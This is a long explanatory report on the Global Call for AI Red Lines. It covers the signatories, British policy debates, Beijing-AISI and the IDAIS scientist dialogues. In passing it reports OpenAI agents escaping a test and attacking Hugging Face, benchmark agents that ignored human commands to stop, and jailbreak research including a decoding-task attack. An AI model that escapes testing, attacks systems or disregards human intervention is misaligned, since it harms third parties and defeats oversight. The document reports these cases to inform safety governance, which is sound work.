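The list of signatories can't establish the organisers' claim, made in their FAQ, that red lines are the measure most widely supported by research institutes, think tanks and independent organisations. It contains only organisations that chose to sign, and it doesn't show how many refused, never heard of the campaign or would prefer another measure. Each entry counts once, whether it is a federation of political foundations or a small consultancy. The totals for organisations and individuals also overlap, because some organisations are counted in one and their heads in the other.

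Other lists of signatories are longer but no more representative. More than 30,000 people signed the March 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, but the laboratories continued them. By September 2026, a different group of more than 60 civil-society organisations and experts was calling for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

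In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compared four further open letters on AI published between July and October 2026. One had 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. Another had 84, mostly from academics, civil-society groups and technical experts outside the rich West. The letters shared many concerns, including the pace of development and the need for independent oversight, but relatively few signatories. Pielemeier, whose Global Network Initiative helped to organise the second letter, took this as a sign of poor coordination across the field. It also means a government can't learn what "civil society" wants from any one list, including the Global Call's.

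A commenter on *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* objected that winning a Nobel Prize or leading a country doesn't mean that someone understands AI, and that pressure for change should come from ordinary people. This is fair for some signatories, such as Stephen Fry, whose signature mainly shows his own opinion. It is unfair to Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent the methods behind current AI systems, and to Üzümcü, who ran an organisation that inspects chemical weapons sites.

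The organisers also count generously when they advertise 15 recipients of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Of the 65 people featured on the website, 12 won one of these prizes personally. The total reaches 15 only if the count includes Üzümcü and two climate scientists, whose organisations, the OPCW and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, won the Nobel Peace Prize.

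Famous signatories have brought access. Within days of the launch, Bengio presented the Global Call to the UN Security Council, and Segerie counted 300 media mentions. He thought headlines about Nobel laureates wanting global AI regulation were "already pretty good", even if governments never adopted the policy. Few of the hundred organisations could have got that hearing alone, but ministers who hear from a laureate still don't know how many of their own voters agree.

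## Why did British groups back red lines, and has their government followed?

British groups support red lines for different reasons. Demos is mainly concerned with trust in democracy, human-rights groups with surveillance and manipulation, and campaigners such as ControlAI with systems that nobody can control. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham began to use some of their language, but his plans still did not include the law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) that Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto.

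### Demos and the other British signatories

Demos is a cross-party think tank in London, founded in 1993 and run as a charity. Charitable foundations, public bodies and companies fund it through grants and commissioned research, so Demos can work for a government department and criticise that department in the same year.

The Global Call's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, publishes comments from individual signatories but none from organisations. It shows Demos's name and logo but not its reason for signing, so readers have to infer one from its other work on AI.

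That work is mostly about who gets to decide. Hannah Perry, the think tank's head of research for digital policy, argued that AI tends to be a "centralising force" that removes the public from decisions, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords Holmes warns of increasingly urgent need to regulate AI*. She wanted any British regulation to include a way for ordinary people to deliberate on digital rights and influence them. She also called for a declaration of digital rights as part of a new social contract between state and citizen, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026).

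These concerns fit the Global Call's warnings about disinformation and human rights. They fit its method less well, because the organisers want scientists and diplomats to define the lines, while Demos wants the public involved. Perry's arguments also do not explain why self-replicating software should be banned. Demos may well have signed because it agreed with the general aim, which is all the organisers asked of signatories.

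Three other signatories are based in Britain. Connected by Data campaigns for communities to have more say over how organisations use data about them. Climate Policy Radar uses AI to make climate laws and policies easier to search. Conjecture, an AI company, is the closest of the three to the debate about loss of control. Andrea Miotti worked there before he founded ControlAI. The Safe AI for Children Alliance also appears to be British, and its cause matches the organisers' example of a red line on children.

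Two members of the House of Lords signed as individuals. Tim Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson on science and technology, called the text a "major wake up call" for policymakers and developers. Beeban Kidron, who belongs to no party, founded the children's digital-rights charity 5Rights. Peers, unlike think tanks, can propose amendments to bills. In 2025 Kidron led a revolt in the Lords over AI companies' use of copyrighted work, and the two Houses sent a bill back and forth for weeks before it passed without the protection she wanted.

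### The human-rights case

Global Partners Digital, a London organisation not listed as a signatory, published a fuller argument in July 2026, days before the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva. AI systems now produce convincing text, images and conversation, and people tend to trust automated output as objective. The organisation argues that people who don't understand a system's limits can therefore no longer exercise judgement over it, and that manipulative systems do the most damage to young or vulnerable people.

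The legal argument starts from existing human-rights law, which requires any restriction of a right such as privacy to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. If nobody can show that a practice meets this test, the state must restrict it. Global Partners Digital concludes that red lines apply the same test to AI and create no new obligations. It names biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems built to manipulate or exploit people, because they all reduce individuals to "objects of control".

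This argument is a good answer to governments that describe red lines as radical, but it makes the step from rights to bans look easier than it is. Courts usually judge proportionality case by case, asking who is under surveillance, for what purpose, and whether a milder measure would work, while a red line rules out such case-by-case judgment. Most people could accept this for social scoring, but predictive policing is harder because the term covers both software that rates individuals and maps of where burglaries are likely. Global Partners Digital also treats human-rights law as binding on companies, but treaties bind companies mainly through national law, so the argument depends on legislation.

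It also applies little to red lines on AI behaviour, because a model that copies itself inside a laboratory may alarm its developers without yet violating anybody's rights.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses and several parties, nevertheless put both concerns into one set of recommendations. It proposed bans on subliminal techniques, on software that claims to infer people's emotions, and on improper profiling or use of biometric data, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. It also wanted to prohibit the development of very powerful systems that might evade human control. The details, which are the hardest part to draft, are still undecided, and the public would be consulted on them.

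### How far should the limits go?

ControlAI wants the strictest limits. The non-profit drafted a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can get round or disable the human authorities responsible.

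The definition avoids an argument about how to measure intelligence, but a specialised hacking system might meet it without being superintelligent in any ordinary sense. If a developer can find out what a system can do only by building it, a ban on the finished product also comes too late. The bill tries to deal with this by letting the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that go into such systems. Much would depend on how ministers used that power, since many precursors, including chips and data, are also used in ordinary AI.

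Darren Jones, a former Labour minister, also wants international rules on superintelligence, but he would allow companies to build it. In a September letter to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD, he asked for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development" of superintelligence and said he did not mean a ban on innovation (quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Sobel and Jones belong to the same party and responded to much the same events, but they differ on whether any safeguard could make superintelligence acceptable.

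The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, has put more effort into general legislation. Its director, Gaia Marcus, warned at a parliamentary event that "wait and see" inevitably becomes "whack-a-mole", with ministers chasing one harm after another. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks, has concentrated on preparedness and in 2024 urged the government to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. The Tony Blair Institute has been more interested in getting the state to adopt AI quickly, but in 2023 it also proposed a national laboratory to research the safety of advanced systems.

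Neither these three nor ControlAI were on the Global Call's list of signatory organisations in July 2026. A minister could therefore meet several of the best-known British AI policy groups without meeting a signatory, and their requests would range from an incident-reporting scheme to a total ban.

### Evidence, polls and letters

The human-rights committee's inquiry was one of the more open ways for British groups to put such requests to politicians. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee recorded more than 70 written submissions and ten sessions of oral evidence from campaigners, academics, companies, regulators and the AI minister. One witness called the government's public position "uncritical and deregulatory", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The committee was milder, finding that ministers had focused on growth but had taken important steps on some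 risks, especially in national security. It rejected the more relaxed view of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

Campaigners also cite opinion polls. YouGov found that nearly four in five Britons supported a UK AI regulator, 90% wanted approval before companies trained frontier models, and 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. Only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the national interest on safety. Such large majorities show that regulation would be popular, but not how much people care about it. Hardly anyone would oppose a power to shut down AI already described as unsafe, and voters might answer differently if regulation meant a slower health service or a lost investment.

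ControlAI has gone directly to lawmakers. On 11 September 2026 it published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill and seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). This is an impressive result for a small non-profit, but the government said the bill was not the right approach.

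AI companies also have access to the government. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the days before his November statement. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, a parliamentary committee wrote to ministers to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In the letter, published by UK Parliament, the committee's chair also raised concern that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role while chairing a state research agency.

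### A promised law that has not arrived

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a pledge that LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quoted back to the party. That July, the government's first King's Speech, which set out its planned legislation, repeated the idea more cautiously. Officials then expected a draft bill by the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025. Computer Weekly complained that neither had appeared by spring 2026. The 2026 King's Speech instead included a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would strengthen regulators' duty to support economic growth, according to the charity Glitch's *AI* briefing.

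The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. Sobel introduced his bill the next day, and the human-rights committee asked for a much wider bill on 14 September. Sobel also chairs the committee, so the two demands were not entirely separate, but its members included Conservatives and Liberal Democrats.

The committee wanted a single AI regulator with the power to keep unacceptable systems off the market. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) explains that existing laws apply mainly once someone uses a system, so responsibility falls on users rather than designers. For example, a hospital might have to answer for a flaw that only the developer could have found. The committee also asked for a timetable for ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention.

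Ministers had two months to reply to the committee (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). Parliament scheduled the main debate on Sobel's bill for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and this one was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The article also reported that the government had rejected the idea of an emergency "kill switch".

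By 30 November, Burnham's tone was very different. He told MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called on nations to "draw a line in the sand" so that humans always keep control. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reported that he had acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough. He set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to make AI safety a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

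This is a real change of priorities, but Burnham's line in the sand isn't a red line in the Global Call's sense. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI that serves the public good. These are goals, and none prohibits companies from building a particular system or governments from using AI in a particular way. Burnham "asked" companies to be transparent. The binding measure in his statement, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would require hospitals, energy suppliers, data centres and other essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would therefore regulate the likely victims of an AI-assisted attack more strictly than the companies whose models made the attack easier.

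There is a reasonable case for Britain to wait before banning the development of certain systems on its own. Most frontier developers are American, so a British ban would fall mainly on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and might only move the work abroad. But this doesn't rule out forbidding particular uses in Britain, as the committee proposed, or requiring developers to submit models for testing before they sell them there.

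### Why the AI Security Institute tests and does not campaign

Ministers often defend this record by pointing to UK AISI. Asked about Jones's letter in September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said Britain had the best-funded AI security institute in the world. The institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives roughly $10 million a year, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

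Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the idea came out of a meeting he held that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks. It is part of the science ministry, and its officials must serve whichever party is in power. They can tell a minister that a model is dangerous, but publicly demanding that the minister ban it would breach their role.

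There is also a practical reason. The institute has no statutory power, so it relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing. A company might be less willing to hand over an unreleased model to an organisation that was campaigning to prohibit it.

The institute's testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tested, although they needed several hours to find a general way round one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation. A supporter of red lines could cite these results as evidence that built-in refusals aren't enough, and a company could cite them as evidence of rapid improvement. The institute took neither side because, DIGIT reported, it did not intend to make policy recommendations in the report.

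Private advice may have achieved more than any public appeal. Before Burnham's statement, the institute wrote to him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, but stressed that it was "highly uncertain" about the pace (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026)). Days earlier, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. The commentator Tom Ough credited the attack and the letter with finally getting the prime minister "truly exercised" about AI, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). That is one journalist's reading, and the autumn's campaigning may have made Burnham more willing to listen. But the public saw the letter only because he asked the institute to publish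 it, and a less worried prime minister could have kept it private.

The human-rights committee would give the institute a basis in law and require developers of powerful models to submit them for testing, so the institute would no longer depend on the companies' goodwill. It would still be part of the state, and Parliament would have to decide what should happen when a model failed.

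## What is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and is it civil society?

Beijing-AISI is a research institute that the Beijing city government set up and supervises, so it isn't civil society in the sense of an organisation outside both the state and business. But its dean, Zeng Yi, warned about human extinction before Chinese regulators described AI escaping human control, so it would be a mistake to treat the signature as simply the government's.

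### Who runs the institute

Beijing-AISI opened in September 2024, according to *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, reports that the local government founded Beijing-AISI two months after Shanghai created a similar body. Liu Chao Lab, a partner group at Beijing Normal University, calls it a "new type of research and development institution" supervised by the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology.

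"New type" is an official category. National guidance from 2019 encourages such institutions to combine public and private money and lets them register as non-profits, public institutions or companies, so the label doesn't establish Beijing-AISI's legal form. We know who supervises the institute, but neither the partner lab's profile nor Beijing-AISI's own page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face gives a budget, a funder or a headcount.

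The supervising bureau's main job is to develop the city's industry. Beijing had more than 2,400 AI companies in 2024, about half the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025). The bureau has good reason to want those companies' products to be safe, but also to dislike a ban on something they sell. Britain has a similar conflict of interest, since UK AISI is part of a ministry that also promotes AI.

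Most of Beijing-AISI's researchers seem to come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national science academy. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists affiliations for 21 authors. Twenty belong to Beijing-AISI, but only one of them belongs to it alone, and 17 also work in a laboratory at the Academy's Institute of Automation. Most also list a city laboratory for "superalignment", meaning research on keeping AI that is more capable than people in line with human interests. The Institute of Automation leads that laboratory too, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*.

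One paper's author list suggests that Beijing-AISI is largely an existing Academy team under a new name, although an author list is not a full record of staff. The institute also has commercial ties. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has a co-author who worked for Wenge Technology, a corporate partner of the institute.

### What its researchers have found

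Much of the institute's early work concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety training. In one paper, its researchers adjusted about 5% of a model's internal state while it was running to make jailbreaks harder. In another, they attacked models by first giving them a laborious decoding task, which made their safety training less effective.

ForesightSafety Bench, published in February 2026, is more relevant to red lines. It is a benchmark, or standard set of tests, covering 94 kinds of risk in three tiers:

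- fundamental safety, such as hate speech and breaches of privacy
- extended safety, including robots, dangerous science, manipulation, self-replication and loss of human control
- industrial safety, meaning risks in particular sectors such as health care and finance

Tong and colleagues tested 22 American and Chinese models with ordinary prompts and then with five jailbreak methods. A main measure was the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful response. Anthropic's Claude models were the safest overall, though the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's GPT models matched them or came close. Meta's Llama models performed well on direct requests, but jailbreaks raised their attack success rate at least several-fold on the fundamental tests.

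Nearly all the models did well on the fundamental and industrial tests and much worse on those covering agents, robots, science and existential risks. In some agent tasks, models kept pursuing their goal and ignored commands from humans trying to intervene. A ban on systems that people can't shut down would have to address this behaviour.

Tong and colleagues are too confident that there is a general trade-off between performance and safety. They point to a version of DeepSeek's V3.2 model tuned for long reasoning, which was less safe than the ordinary version. A single pair of models can't establish a general trade-off, because DeepSeek may simply have put less safety training into the tuned version. The ranking also can't show whether any model crosses a red line, since even the safest of the 18 models might be too dangerous to release. Negotiators would need a pass mark, which the ranking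 doesn't provide.

The results are some evidence of the institute's independence, because researchers who only wanted to please Beijing would be unlikely to rank an American company's models first.

### Zeng Yi's warnings and his July article

Zeng studies brain-inspired AI and has advised the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Health Organization. He was still at the Academy's Institute of Automation in November 2025, when he gave the lecture described in Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025). By July 2026 he was writing as a professor at Renmin University of China. He also sat on the board of China's national committee on AI governance, according to SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a Singapore government conference profile, so he has advised the state whose policies a red line would restrict.

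Zeng has issued blunt warnings abroad. He signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and warned the UN Security Council of the same danger, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's (2025) study for the Carnegie Endowment, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. In his comment for *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, he wrote that red lines need "unity of knowing and acting" from both humans and AI. The phrase comes from the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, who held that people who truly know what is right will do it. By that standard, signing a statement is not enough, but Zeng didn't say which acts he would forbid.

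Ten months later he wrote in the Global Times (2026), a Communist Party newspaper, about that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai. He praised the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had just agreed to establish at China's proposal, and credited China with three "unique institutional advantages", starting with a "whole-of-nation approach" to development and security. He called for "guardrails" but didn't mention red lines, extinction or the Global Call, whose deadline was then less than six months away.

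The two texts are compatible. The Global Call's organisers hoped to work through the UN, and Zeng told a Beijing seminar in the same week that the UN was "uniquely positioned" to be the central platform for AI safety, the Global Times reported. But the Global Call implies that every government, including Zeng's own, still has to act, whereas the July article gives the impression that China was already doing what was needed.

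Zeng's research centre at the Academy was using language close to the official wording a year before he signed the Global Call. *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*, which the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance published on its website in September 2024, described the purpose of AI safety as "steady and healthy development". It would therefore be wrong to conclude that Zeng had changed his mind.

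In November 2026 he returned to catastrophic risk, co-leading the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of a state-run internet forum. The report's contributors included staff of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes loss of control, deception and self-replication. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing systems before deployment, setting capability thresholds in advance and having a way to shut systems down.

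A threshold is a red line only if crossing it means that nobody may release the system, and the executive summary doesn't include that prohibition. The report also leaves out military AI, so it doesn't show Zeng's current view on nuclear command or autonomous weapons.

### A different body from China's "AI safety institute"

Beijing-AISI is easy to confuse with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit. It is a network of eight existing institutions, with Tsinghua University at its centre, and its main purpose is to represent China in talks abroad. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no evidence that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget.

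Zeng contributed to the confusion. In June 2024 he announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", and that September he showed a slide at the UN naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. At the time, groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing to become the national institute. When CnAISDA published its members, Beijing-AISI was not among them, as DigiChina pointed out, but the Academy's Institute of Automation was. Singer and colleagues nevertheless say Zeng helped build CnAISDA. They also say Beijing-AISI "functions like an AISI" for the city of Beijing.

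The table gives CnAISDA's members as of February 2025 and the Global Call's signatories as of July 2026. It leaves out five CnAISDA members that didn't sign.

| Organisation | What it is | Signed the Global Call | Member of CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-AISI | City-supervised research institute | Yes | No |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Government-backed research institute | Yes | Yes |
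| Shanghai AI Research Institute | Research institute | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | Developer of large AI models | Yes | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research institute | No | Yes |
| Institute of Automation | Part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | No | Yes |

CnAISDA did not sign the Global Call either, though in the text it circulated in Paris it asked scientists and governments to agree on "risks and red lines" and proposed early-warning thresholds for systems that might threaten humanity. Two of its leading figures, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, signed the Global Call as individuals. CnAISDA may not remain China's main voice on the subject. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new world AI organisation would replace it.

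### The other Chinese signatories

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is the only one of CnAISDA's eight members that signed. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the American think tank IAPS, classes it as government-backed. Singapore has worked with BAAI on testing AI systems for weaknesses. BAAI is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to it, so American institutions may find it harder to work with BAAI on checking compliance with a red line.

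The Shanghai AI Research Institute is separate from the better-known Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Global Call's website shows only the institute's name and logo, which are not enough to judge how close it is to the city government or why it signed.

Z.ai would probably give up more under a red line than the research institutes. In 2024, when it was called Zhipu AI, it signed the voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit. It also releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Hugging Face used one of them, GLM-5.2, to analyse the July attack by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. If Z.ai discovered a forbidden capability after release, it could stop distributing the model but couldn't remove the copies people had already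 downloaded.

### What law and party oversight allow

Many Chinese non-profits need a government sponsor, which also reviews their work every year. Some groups, including scientific ones, have been able to register without a sponsor in certain places, but they still answer to the registration authorities. The Communist Party's constitution requires a party branch in any organisation with at least three party members. University presidents are generally party officials, as Singer and colleagues note, and their institutions' research priorities follow national objectives.

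China also restricts foreign funding. A law in force since 2017 puts foreign non-profits under police supervision and bars Chinese organisations from accepting money from any that have neither registered nor filed notice of a temporary activity. A Chinese AI safety group would therefore struggle to fund itself with foreign foundation grants, which support many such groups elsewhere.

These rules don't require researchers to clear every open letter with an official, and they leave considerable room to discuss extinction. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Criticising the party or the police is much riskier. Beijing-AISI could sign a text whose organisers cite mass surveillance as an example of what to ban, but it could hardly campaign against surveillance by the Chinese police.

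Some Chinese groups are closer to civil society than Beijing-AISI is. Concordia AI, for example, says in its *AI Safety in China #1* that it is independent and neither affiliated with nor funded by any government or political group. This is its own account, and it works under the same laws as Beijing-AISI. Concordia AI was not among the Global Call's signatories in July 2026.

### Conviction, permission or a free gesture?

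The best evidence that some Chinese scientists mean what they signed is that they expressed similar views before those views were official policy. Zeng signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Chinese regulators first described AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control in September 2024, according to The Straits Times. Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews, also found that the experts behind CnAISDA appear genuinely worried.

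Other statements are weaker evidence of conviction. In November 2025, according to Liu Chao Lab (2025), Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh launched a declaration that researchers should be neutral, responsible and far-sighted, which few scientists would refuse to endorse. A statement that could be risky to make would be more convincing. For example, Beijing-AISI could publish a test in which a Chinese model copied itself without permission, and ask regulators to stop the model's release.

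The authorities evidently tolerate the signatures. Zeng was still dean in July 2026, when a party newspaper published his article. By then President Xi Jinping was saying that AI should always remain under human control, so a warning about losing control was hardly dissent. But officials don't tolerate everything. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the minister of state security listed six risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, while Beijing rejected American calls to slow development. The state newspaper China Daily called those calls a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

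If a Chinese institute demanded a moratorium and its head kept the job, this tolerance would extend further than it appears to. If Chinese signatories spoke freely about self-replication for years but never about surveillance, that would suggest they say only what officials permit.

The most sceptical explanation is that signing required no sacrifice and suited official policy. The Global Call names no red lines, so no Chinese institution accepted a ban by signing it. Singer and colleagues suspect that the party backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted a place in global discussions, and signing an international appeal could serve the same purpose. This explanation would be strong if the signatories drafted no red line, changed nothing in their own work and went on praising government initiatives. Zeng's July article fits it, but ForesightSafety Bench fits it less well, because his institute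 did research on the dangers that the Global Call names.

The best explanation for why Zeng, Yao and Xue signed is that they believed in the red lines and officials tolerated their signing. There is much less evidence about BAAI, Z.ai and the Shanghai AI Research Institute, and the support from all three may plausibly have been a gesture that required nothing of them.

### The same questions for Western signatories

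Many Western signatories also have government or commercial ties. The Foundation for European Progressive Studies, the think tank of Europe's socialist parties, gets much of its money from the European Parliament. Its president, Maria João Rodrigues, is a former Portuguese minister. On funding alone, its claim to be separate from the state is weaker than Concordia AI's.

The Center for AI Safety has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation built on the fortune of a Facebook co-founder. The center's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, also advises the AI companies xAI and Scale AI, according to *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*. These ties could affect which bans the organisation presses for, though they don't make his concern insincere. Anyone who discounts Zeng's signature because of his government posts has similar reason to question Hendrycks's.

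Some Western supporters also work with Zeng. Nicolas Miailhe founded and chairs The Future Society, one of the groups behind the Global Call. He contributed to the World Internet Conference report on behalf of AI Safety Connect, another signatory. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-directs a China-UK research centre on AI ethics, according to the World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025). Such collaboration is normal among academics and gives foreigners useful access to Chinese experts, but they might lose that access if they criticised Beijing too loudly.

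The clearest difference is whether an organisation can publicly oppose its own government. The French group CeSIA criticised President Macron's declaration on AI security, whereas Zeng in July praised the world AI organisation that China had proposed. He may have raised doubts in private, as advisers in many countries do, but outsiders cannot tell.

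## How do experts from rival countries agree on a common text?

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on common texts by meeting as individuals, keeping to dangers that neither side wants and leaving awkward terms undefined. A group of them named five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. The Global Call, 18 months later, left the choice of red lines to governments. The signatories didn't have to carry out anything they signed, which made agreement easier but also makes the texts easy for governments to ignore.

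### Who meets and who writes

The group met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of track-two meetings. Four computer scientists convened the first in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and two Tsinghua University professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that says it takes no funding from corporate AI laboratories, hosts the series. The forum started inside the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

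The forum works with local partners. BAAI co-hosted the Beijing meeting, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, co-hosted the one in Shanghai. A well-connected Chinese host presumably makes it easier to get officials and executives to attend.

Most signatories are academics, but the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also include people with commercial or official positions. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, signed in Beijing, as did ByteDance's head of research and the head of Singapore's AI safety institute. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has signed three of the four statements, and a researcher from Anthropic has signed two.

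The organisers describe a similar routine for the meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The scientists first discuss risks and possible rules, then turn the discussion into a statement and present it to a political audience. In Venice, former heads of state joined only after the scientists had developed the text, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Politicians therefore have little chance to weaken the text, although a scientist who will meet officials the next day may still be careful about what to sign.

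In their accounts of the process, the organisers don't say who writes the first draft, what the group cuts or whether anyone refuses to sign. For example, Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the meeting that his laboratory co-hosted but isn't on the list of signatories, and the organisers give no reason.

The dialogues publish each statement in English and Chinese, and the two versions of the first one don't quite match. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces both. In English, the signatories believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese text uses 将, which normally means "will". In English, developers should satisfy regulators that their systems won't cross a red line, while the Chinese text also requires the regulators' approval. These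 differences may just be loose translation, but the Chinese version is stronger in both places, so the Chinese signatories evidently didn't tone the statement down for readers at home.

### From Oxford to Beijing

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and the 19 signatories released their statement on 31 October 2023, just before the Bletchley Park summit. They recommended "clear red lines" but did not specify any. If a system crossed one, its operator would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

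Two of the 19 later worked for organisations that signed the Global Call. Zeng Yi became dean of Beijing-AISI, and Elizabeth Seger, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, became director of digital policy at Demos. Demos therefore employed someone who had backed red lines alongside Zeng, though that doesn't explain why it signed.

In Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, about two dozen people agreed on a list of red lines, which they called non-exhaustive. The table shows key words from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) alongside the closest of the Global Call's ten examples.

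| Beijing red line | What it forbids | What it leaves undefined | Closest Global Call example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", including by creating new systems of similar or greater ability | What counts as an improvement; whether one approval covers later copies | Self-replication, which requires human authorisation but not human assistance |
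| Power seeking | Actions by a system "to unduly increase its power and influence" | When an increase is undue | None |
| Assisting weapon development | Systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or that violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | How much help is substantial, and compared with what; how software could violate a treaty that binds states | Weapons of mass destruction |
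| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out attacks on its own "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | How large a loss is serious; what harm is equivalent | Cyber-attack, which concerns the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
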